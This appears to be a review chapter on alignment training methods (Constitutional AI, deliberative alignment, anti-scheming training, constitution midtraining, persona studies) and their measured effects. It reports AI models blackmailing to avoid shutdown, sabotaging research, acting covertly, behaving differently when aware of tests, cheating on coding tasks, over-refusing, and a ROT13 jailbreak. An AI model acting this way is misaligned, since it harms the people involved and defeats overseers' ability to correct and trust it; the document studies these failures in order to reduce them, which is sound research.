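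Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful, but it made no noticeable difference for large models. Many critiques were inaccurate. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision removed the harmful advice, yet the fourth critique was that the answer might be too intense for young children, whom the user had never mentioned. Using more principles did not clearly improve harmlessness scores. The supervised stage therefore seems to depend mostly on the model's existing ability to remove harmful content from an answer when instructed to.

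### From a comparison to a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pre-trained, receives the conversation, both responses as options A and B, and a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label comes from the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two options.

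Suppose that for the wifi request, response A explains why hacking is wrong and response B gives partial help. If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.10, rescaling them to sum to one gives A a soft label of $p = 0.75$. The reward model then learns from

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

With $p = 1$, this is the reward-model loss from the previous section. With $p = 0.75$, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, about 1.10. A hard label of 1 would push the gap up without limit. IPO's finite target addresses the same problem in direct losses. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

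They also tried letting the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. Its written reasoning usually settled on one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They therefore restricted the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the target gap could not exceed about 0.41. Without this restriction, the trained policies gave more extreme responses.

From there, the training is the same as RLHF. The following table separates the losses from the sources of the labels.

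| Step | Training text | Source of the target or label | Loss or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT for harmlessness | Harmful prompts with revised responses | The helpful model, under critique and revision instructions | Ordinary SFT loss |
| Reward model, harmlessness | 182,831 pairs from the fine-tuned model | The feedback model, applying a principle | Reward-model loss with soft labels |
| Reward model, helpfulness | 135,296 pairs of model responses | Crowdworkers | Reward-model loss |
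| RL | The policy's own samples | The combined reward model | The same objective as RLHF |

Researchers call the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). AI feedback replaced human labels for harm, but people still supplied all the helpfulness labels, and human feedback had also trained the model that wrote the drafts and revisions.

### What the 2022 experiments showed

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose between their responses. They judged the models trained with AI feedback to be more harmless than those trained on human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues describe the new models as "virtually never evasive". Their earlier assistant often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions, while the new models explained their objections.

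In that comparison, the crowdworkers' instructions changed as well as the source of the labels. Those who labelled the older data picked the more harmless response, which was often an evasive one. Those who judged the final models had instructions to prefer a response that explained itself over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. This put the older model at a disadvantage, and people labelling under the new instructions might have produced a similar improvement. On a separate measure, which scored the harm in a conversation without comparing two responses, both kinds of model became steadily less harmful during training.

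On 438 test comparisons, larger feedback models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless response, and step-by-step reasoning helped the largest ones further. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is evidence that AI labels can be accurate, but it does not show how a policy trained on them behaves in new situations. Bai and colleagues treat resistance to adversarial prompts as a goal for later work.

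AI labels did not prevent overoptimisation. After too much RL, the policy's answers became overly harsh or contained stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI uses its principles to guide the labels and revisions, but does not train the policy on their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model trained this way has to infer the rules from examples, and proposes teaching it the text directly. The method applies to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

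OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then placed the relevant parts of its safety policy, $s$, in front of each prompt $x$, and had the model generate a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $y$. A reward model with access to the policy filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompt and trained on what remained:

$$(c, y) \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

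This is again the ordinary SFT loss, but the target text now includes reasoning about the policy. Since the prompt omits the policy during training, the model can reproduce that reasoning only by learning to recall the relevant rules. In a subsequent RL stage, the same policy-aware reward model scored the model's answers.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, with instructions not to print the decoded message. The user wants an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site so the police can't find him. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the attempt to get around the policy, recalls the rule against helping people break the law and concludes that it should refuse.

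The OpenAI o1 System Card (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a long chain of thought. An automated grader checked how often each model avoided disallowed output and how often it complied with harmless requests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided disallowed output, standard set | 99% | 100% |
| Avoided disallowed output, challenging set | 71.3% | 92% |
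| Avoided disallowed output, toxic real conversations | 94.5% | 98% |
| Complied with harmless requests, standard set | 91% | 93% |
| Complied with harmless requests, XSTest | 92.4% | 94% |
| Avoided disallowed output, text with images | 99% | 96% |
| Complied with harmless requests, text with images | 48% | 96% |

XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI also reports large gains on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, where it scored each model against the most effective tenth of the attack techniques for each prompt. It concluded that o1 was better at avoiding both harm and over-refusal. The text results support this, but with images, over-refusal fell sharply while disallowed output rose from 1% to 4%.

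These figures compare two models that differ in far more than their safety training. o1 was trained with large-scale RL for reasoning, which might help a model recognise a disguised request even without a memorised policy. Zvi Mowshowitz also objected in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the tested jailbreaks were designed for models without this kind of training, so attackers could be expected to develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought. He argued too that the method helps a well-intentioned model apply rules more accurately but does nothing to correct bad aims.

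Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version of the method on small open models. They trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on chains of thought from larger reasoning models ("teachers"), then applied GRPO to some of the students. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. The students had learned the style of reasoning but did not apply it consistently. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, the students often gave one unsafe response while most of the others were safe.

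The unsafe responses also resembled the student's behaviour before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the KL divergence between the trained student and its starting model at each token tended to be lower on unsafe responses. They then used a related measure to pick the response, out of eight, on which the two models' internal representations differed most. This cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, but scores fell by about 8% on a maths test and 11% on a general knowledge test. The same automated safety classifier filtered the training data, supplied the RL reward and judged the results, so the safety scores may partly reflect its errors. The findings may also not apply to o1, which was trained on examples from OpenAI's own reasoning model rather than another developer's.

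### Training against covert behaviour

OpenAI later worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to extend the method from refusing harmful requests to reducing scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses covert actions as a stand-in for scheming and defines them as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The researchers trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall and apply a short specification. Its first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and others require the model to report violations and to refuse and escalate if it can't comply.

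Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini in a narrow set of environments that gave them an incentive to break rules secretly. The 26 test evaluations covered a much wider range of situations, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. Different researchers built these evaluations separately from the training environments. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

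The improvement was much smaller when OpenAI ran the models on conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic, where a model might claim to have fixed code when it had not. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods, and does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

One possible reason is that the models noticed the tests. Apollo Research found that after anti-scheming training, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3, and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. When the researchers edited o3's chains of thought, removing these mentions increased covert actions and inserting them reduced such actions, so awareness of a test affects behaviour.

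The increase in explicit mentions is too small to account for the whole improvement. If awareness affected only the samples where it appeared in the reasoning, the extra 2.2 percentage points for o3 could explain at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point drop in its covert actions. For o4-mini, the increase could explain up to 4.6 of 8.4 points. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and these counts don't measure how often that happened. Explicit mentions also rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during a separate RL run aimed purely at capabilities, so the problem is not specific to anti-scheming training.

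In the same study, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8% after further training on skills such as coding, but stayed far below the original 8.7%. In another experiment, the researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then applied the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but determined testers could still find cases where the model acted on it. The model had not tried to resist the training, and a model that did might be harder to correct.

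### Specific and general principles

If a written principle can replace thousands of labels, its wording could matter a great deal. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, compared two constitutions. The specific one targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The general one had nine principles that all amounted to doing what is best for humanity.

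Two reward models were trained on the same questions and response pairs, one with labels based on specific principles and the other with labels based on general ones, so any difference in results came from the wording of the principles. At 175 billion parameters, the general principles were nearly as good as the specific ones for some traits, but they did worse on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity. On those statements, the reward model trained with general principles preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because the statements are less obviously linked to humanity's interests. The general principles did better at detecting ordinary harmful content. In smaller models, they were not effective against the problematic traits.

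Kundu and colleagues also varied the size of the model that wrote the responses, while keeping the questions, the specific principles and the feedback model fixed. A model with 6.4 billion parameters produced more useful training pairs than one with 175 billion, possibly because its responses varied more. A label is informative only if the two responses differ in a way that is relevant to the principle.

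The researchers then ran RL with the general principles. When the reward model also learned from human helpfulness labels, the policy was about as helpful as one trained with regular Constitutional AI and nearly as harmless. The policy trained without those labels became evasive after roughly 250 steps. Both runs used the same principles, so avoiding evasiveness depended on the helpfulness labels.

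Both policies also expressed much less desire for power or survival. Some of the tests that suggest this are hard to interpret, because they don't distinguish a model that states no ambitions from one that avoids stating any view. The policies answered "No" to nearly every question about whether they would make a given statement, including one in favour of welcoming immigrants, and when they answered at length, they declined to take a position.

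Kundu and colleagues see a potentially huge problem in leaving the model to decide what is good for humanity, because its interpretation depends on the pre-training data and will vary with culture and language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, adds that a bias in that interpretation would be hard to detect before the model is in use. More specific principles leave less room for interpretation, and in Kundu and colleagues' 2023 experiments they gave finer control over particular harms.

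### Principles that match human choices and principles that models follow

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined the wording of 185 principles. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, applied each principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two responses. On average, the model's choices agreed with theirs 57.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

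Positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable response, matched people's choices more often than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the least unreliable response. The odds ratio was 1.27, so if a negative principle matched people's choices 55% of the time, its positive counterpart would match them about 61% of the time. Principles about specific behaviour also did better than principles about character traits, but the difference was much smaller.

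Kyrychenko and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3-8B with ORPO, one using labels based on Anthropic's 58 principles and the other using labels based on 15 of them. For each principle, a separate Llama-3-8B judged whether the trained model's responses followed it better than the untrained version's did. The models did well on several negative principles about caution and neutrality (win rates above 55%). They did badly on abstract positive principles about rights and the good of humanity (win rates below 35%), although principles of this kind had agreed best with human choices.

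The researchers suggest that models handle clear rules better than abstract ideals, though there are exceptions. The models trained on 58 and 15 principles had their lowest win rates, 23.3% and 21.0% respectively, on a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. Averaged over all principles, the trained models won about 46% of comparisons, so the judge slightly preferred the untrained version. The trained models were clearly better on separate safety benchmarks. The model trained on 15 principles scored 0.679 on jailbreak resistance, compared with 0.580 for the model trained on 58 and 0.447 for the untrained version. It was also the least prone to over-refusal.

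A weak judge could account for some of this. Kundu and colleagues found that their general principles were ineffective against subtle traits in models with fewer than 175 billion parameters, and here a model with 8 billion parameters both labelled the training pairs and graded the results. The training pairs could also be a cause, because they came from an existing dataset about avoiding harm and the researchers did not rewrite the responses. If neither response in a pair did much to promote equality, for example, a principle about equality could not teach the model to do so.

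### Claude's constitution

Anthropic now relies on a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that it plays a crucial role in training and is the final authority on Claude's character, and that Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company uses the document directly to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, according to the Bloomberg report *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The ranking corresponds to the comparison step of the 2022 method. The synthetic data could include revised answers as well as other kinds of text.

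Some of that training evidently exposed the model to the text of the constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version that was not in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was used in training. The published constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, whereas each of the 2022 principles was a sentence or two.

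Much of the additional text explains why Anthropic wants particular behaviour. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for users to manipulate. They keep a few absolute prohibitions for those reasons, but otherwise favour judgement, partly because they think it generalises better than unexplained rules. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the user might learn more broadly that protecting itself matters more than meeting the user's needs. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding of how training works. A test would need to hold the desired behaviour fixed and change only whether the training text explains it.

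## Whether training on reasons and traits carries over to new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that comes close to such a test. The researchers were trying to fix a failure called agentic misalignment. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models using tools such as email sometimes took seriously harmful actions, including blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers measured the problem with three honeypots, scenarios in which the model can advance its goal by doing something unethical: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical action 22% of the time, averaged over the three.

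### Refusals with and without reasons

The team first trained on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and applied SFT to about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, but the misalignment rate fell only to 15%.

They then added instructions to the system prompt while sampling the responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to admit uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, as OpenAI does with its safety policy in deliberative alignment. They again kept only transcripts with the right action. The new responses discussed ethics and values more actively. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%, and enlarging that set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. Results were similar when each dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount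 of data doesn't explain the difference.

Training used the same loss on both datasets, and both showed the same basic choice, but the datasets differed in more than their reasons. The best instructions also told the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The original responses also contained some reasons. In one, an AI that handles repairs for fishing boats declines to sabotage a competing system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares brief moral reasoning with fuller moral reasoning combined with a more deferential attitude.

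In a second dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the AI acts on its own. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains why operators and regulators should be involved, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

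Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved results on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot-like transcripts. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The second result matters more, because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that was not trained on them.

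Claude produced the advice data by drafting and rewriting the user's prompt, answering it under instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewriting the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped rewriting the prompts, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error, but when they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%, close to the model's starting rate.

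One round of editing turned a dataset that hardly worked into one that did, with the same loss and the same kind of prompt. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the final edit could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Explanations compared with more detailed rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of explanations more carefully in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their method adds a midtraining stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from synthetic documents about its specification. The documents resemble ordinary web text rather than conversations, and the loss is the same as in pre-training.

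In a toy experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

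For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the second in length. They trained Alibaba's Qwen models on equal amounts of data for each specification, then tested them for agentic misalignment.

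Adding either subrules or explanations to the bare rules reduced misalignment. Extra detail can therefore provide some of the same benefit as explanation, which a comparison of only bare and explained rules would not show. Explanations were clearly better than subrules at reducing one failure, in which the model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

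Li and colleagues also measured how much the documents add to ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. Using both reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, modelled on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. But on Qwen3-32B, training with written reasoning caught up with up to 80,000 examples, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. For that model, at least, the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed to do well on this test.

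### Documents about Claude and stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues applied a similar method to Claude's constitution. They generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about it, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large mixture of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was high because these experiments used a base model with only light chat training and measured blackmail alone. The 19% is therefore not comparable with the 3% from the earlier SFT experiments.

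Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none specifically targeted blackmail. Some showed an AI setting boundaries or dealing with self-criticism, and narrated its inner state. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether these psychological themes matter or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

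A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But the models still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, a production model.

To see whether the benefits last, the researchers ran RL on four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model:

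| Version | Constitution documents | SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chat and agent transcripts |
| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality responses about avoiding harm |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from the documents and the better SFT data persisted through RL and combined well with it. The RL environments were designed to teach harmlessness, so the result shows that safety-focused RL did not make the earlier training redundant. It does not show whether the gains would also persist through RL unrelated to safety.

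Some of Anthropic's improvement came from varying the training data, without adding any explanation of values. Nearly all of the harmlessness data for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. The researchers added varied system prompts and definitions of tools the model never needed to these chats, but left the users' requests unchanged. RL on a mixture that included the altered chats improved honeypot scores faster than RL on the original chats alone.

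### Why OpenAI found little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker results from midtraining. It reused documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which pre-trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. In that study, more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened this effect but didn't remove it.

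OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action. A second copy got the same amount of text about AIs choosing the misaligned action, and a third got neither set of documents. All three then went through SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

The three models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, but the differences shrank on questions from an AI safety textbook. The two midtrained models scored similarly on most of the seven chat tests, though the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores on the agentic tests, which covered covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, did not differ significantly.

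The two companies' experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, up to about 350 million tokens | Fictional scenarios in which an AI makes one aligned or misaligned choice, about 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Chat SFT, then RL for harmlessness | SFT and RL for reasoning, without safety training |
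| Main comparison | The same later training without documents | No documents, or documents with the opposite choices |
| Tests | Honeypots, questions about the constitution, an automated assessment | Multiple-choice questions, chat tests, agentic tests |

The amount of text was similar, so it is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The presence of reasons doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI's documents also described why the AI avoided the alternative. Two other differences are plausible explanations. Anthropic's documents described the character of the model being trained, while OpenAI's were about other, fictional AIs. Anthropic's later training also rewarded the behaviour in the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems.

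The two studies' results are more similar on blackmail, which both tested with a version of the same scenario. Even in OpenAI's experiment, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs behaved better in this scenario than the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs, and midtraining improved behaviour compared with the version without documents. The results differ mainly in how far the effect extends beyond this scenario.

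OpenAI also found that both midtrained models did at least as well on every chat test as the model that had seen no documents. OpenAI suggests that text about alignment, whatever the fictional AI chooses in it, may make the topic more prominent to the model and so help it learn good behaviour during RL.

### How easily later training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the later training directly. In their invented setting, a model assigns trading crews to shipping runs. Under a charter, each run goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, with further rules to break ties. Under the competing rule, it goes to the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the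 charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules chose the same crew.

When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

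The documents had a stronger influence than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples were consistent with both picking the cheapest crew and following the charter. Only the 164 replacements gave evidence about which rule was right, and they fitted only the first. The documents determined which rule the model followed when the fine-tuning data fitted both, but a small number of consistent demonstrations outweighed them.

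Baines and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on examples that clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. On the two missing clauses, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The documents included many worked examples, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced the examples of the missing clauses with descriptions. This matters because developers hope that midtraining will cover behaviour they can't demonstrate.

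The training algorithm also mattered. In a newer Gemma model fine-tuned with SFT on ambiguous cases, the documents raised charter-following by 34%. With GRPO instead of SFT, and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

These experiments are small and artificial, most conditions had one training run, and Baines and colleagues expect that companies have better methods. They also summarise another study with broadly similar findings, which trained 120-billion-parameter models on documents about Anthropic's constitution. The documents had positive effects in several settings, but after SFT the effects were weaker where the model had to resist active pressure or resolve a conflict.

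### Emergent misalignment and the persona hypothesis

Many researchers use personas to explain why training on stories about a kind AI, or on advice to a power-grid engineer, can affect whether a model commits blackmail. They start from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful advice and deceive users on unrelated subjects.

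According to the persona hypothesis, a model learns during pre-training to imitate the many kinds of people and fictional characters in its training text. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant. Code with hidden security flaws is more likely to come from a malicious or careless author than from a conscientious one. Training on such code may therefore strengthen that kind of character, along with its other habits.

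Some evidence comes from models' internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier OpenAI work that found directions in this activity corresponding to toxic personas. Pushing the activity along these directions reliably increased misaligned behaviour on many tasks. A later OpenAI study found that training on bad advice had suppressed features linked to helpful, advice-giving behaviour, and that reactivating them made the model behave well again.

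Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a research-sabotage scenario when they gave the AI in it a name other than Claude. They think that without enough relevant safety training, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in fiction might. If they are right, the effects of training on narrow good behaviour should also spread to other situations. Two studies tested that prediction in 2026.

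### Rewarding traits directly

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and care about irreversible harm. For each, they had a language model write realistic conversations across twelve domains, with a rubric for grading the response. In one conversation, a user has 50 minutes before an important visitor arrives and wants to brighten the status lights on 620 warehouse robots, which requires a firmware update. The rubric rewards a plan that limits any update to a few robots on chargers, sets conditions for aborting it and states the remaining risk.

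The researchers replaced 5% of a standard RL data mixture with these conversations, without first training on synthetic documents. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point and with the same amount of compute, but only on standard data. The trained model's score on new conversations of the same kind rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

The model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit, both public and internal to OpenAI, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. A control model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant gain.

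To check whether this was real transfer, the researchers trained another model with trait conversations about health only. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement, though it still cheated often. In the reverse control, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health and mental-health tests.

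The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chats, up from 1.5%. But refusals don't explain all the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real user traffic. The model improved on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The average gain of 9.1 points across all 53 implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. OpenAI's anti-scheming training also helped less on realistic traffic than on purpose-built tests. The effect on ordinary users is therefore probably smaller than the 9.1-point average suggests.

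OpenAI's study casts some doubt on the claim that models must learn why good behaviour is good. The rubrics rewarded responses for showing a trait, and the model read no documents explaining its values, yet the improvement spread widely. In Anthropic's experiments, demonstrations alone transferred poorly, but they covered a narrow set of similar honeypots. OpenAI's conversations covered fifteen traits and twelve domains, and even the health-only version rewarded a range of traits. Broad training may provide some of the same benefits as explanations, but no study here has compared the two under equal conditions.

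### Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improved behaviour persists when someone pushes the model towards harm. In one experiment, they began each conversation with a description of a bad medical adviser, which steered the model towards overconfident and misleading guidance. Across five health and mental-health tests, the baseline's average score fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell by about a quarter, from 0.455 to 0.336.

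A description of a careful, helpful adviser improved both models by almost the same amount, so the trait-trained model was not simply ignoring instructions. But the researchers tried only two harmful descriptions, both written in advance, and an attacker could try many more.

A second experiment measured how far scores fell when models were fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The last three tests in the table are not about health.

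| Test | Drop for the model without RL | Drop for the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, but in the trait-trained model the damage spread much less to other behaviour. The comparison model had undergone no RL, whereas the baseline in the other experiments had. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long RL run might have had the same protective effect, so the experiment can't show that the traits were responsible.

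### Whether alignment is one thing

If a single good persona produced all these behaviours, a model that did well on one alignment test should usually do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this on 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. The Spearman correlation between pairs of evaluations averaged 0.107, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both evaluations and around 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

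Randomly shuffled scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation was not due to chance. But it is so weak that the models' ranking on one typical test is almost no help in predicting their ranking on another. Some groups of tests were more closely related. The trait score had correlations of 0.85 with a factuality test and 0.84 with a deception benchmark, but its average correlation with the alignment evaluations was only 0.25.

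Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that shared tendencies affect results across the separate tests. But all 13 models came from one company, and newer ones tended to have better trait scores, so general progress in training could also produce some correlation without any common persona.

One method can improve results on 44 tests at once even though scores on different tests correlate only weakly across existing models, because OpenAI's models differ in many ways that affect each test separately. But the weak correlation limits what developers can infer from a single result. For example, a model that stops blackmailing in a honeypot may be no better at reporting its own mistakes.

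### Four constitutions on unfamiliar harms

The other test of the prediction was whether some principles carry over better than others. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions. Three followed ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which centres on good character. The fourth described a subordinate agent whose goals come entirely from humans.

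The researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that had been trained to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. For each constitution, they generated revised answers as in Constitutional AI and applied SFT to 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. "Broad" models trained on examples covering many kinds of harm, while "narrow" ones covered only harassment or only illegal acts. They removed training examples that overlapped with the harms they planned to test.

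All the narrowly trained models became much safer in general. Even the worst, a subordinate model trained on harassment, gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. Del Pinal and colleagues call this emergent alignment, the reverse of emergent misalignment.

The ranking of the constitutions changed with distance from the training data. Among the broad models, the virtue-ethics version was the safest overall, the consequentialist and deontological versions were about equal, and the subordinate version came last. Among the narrow models, which were trained on harassment alone, the consequentialist version was the safest. On requests for misinformation, the three broad models based on ethical theories did equally well, but the narrow consequentialist version did worse than the other two narrow models based on ethical theories. A developer who chose a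 constitution by testing on familiar harms could therefore pick one that does worse on unfamiliar harms.

All of this could happen if each constitution merely triggered the same generic "good assistant". To test this, Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would endorse each of 360 statements typical of the different outlooks, none of which had appeared in training. They scored each model on how strongly it favoured its own outlook, compared with the other outlooks and with the other models. The maximum score was 8, and random rankings would average 5.

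| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
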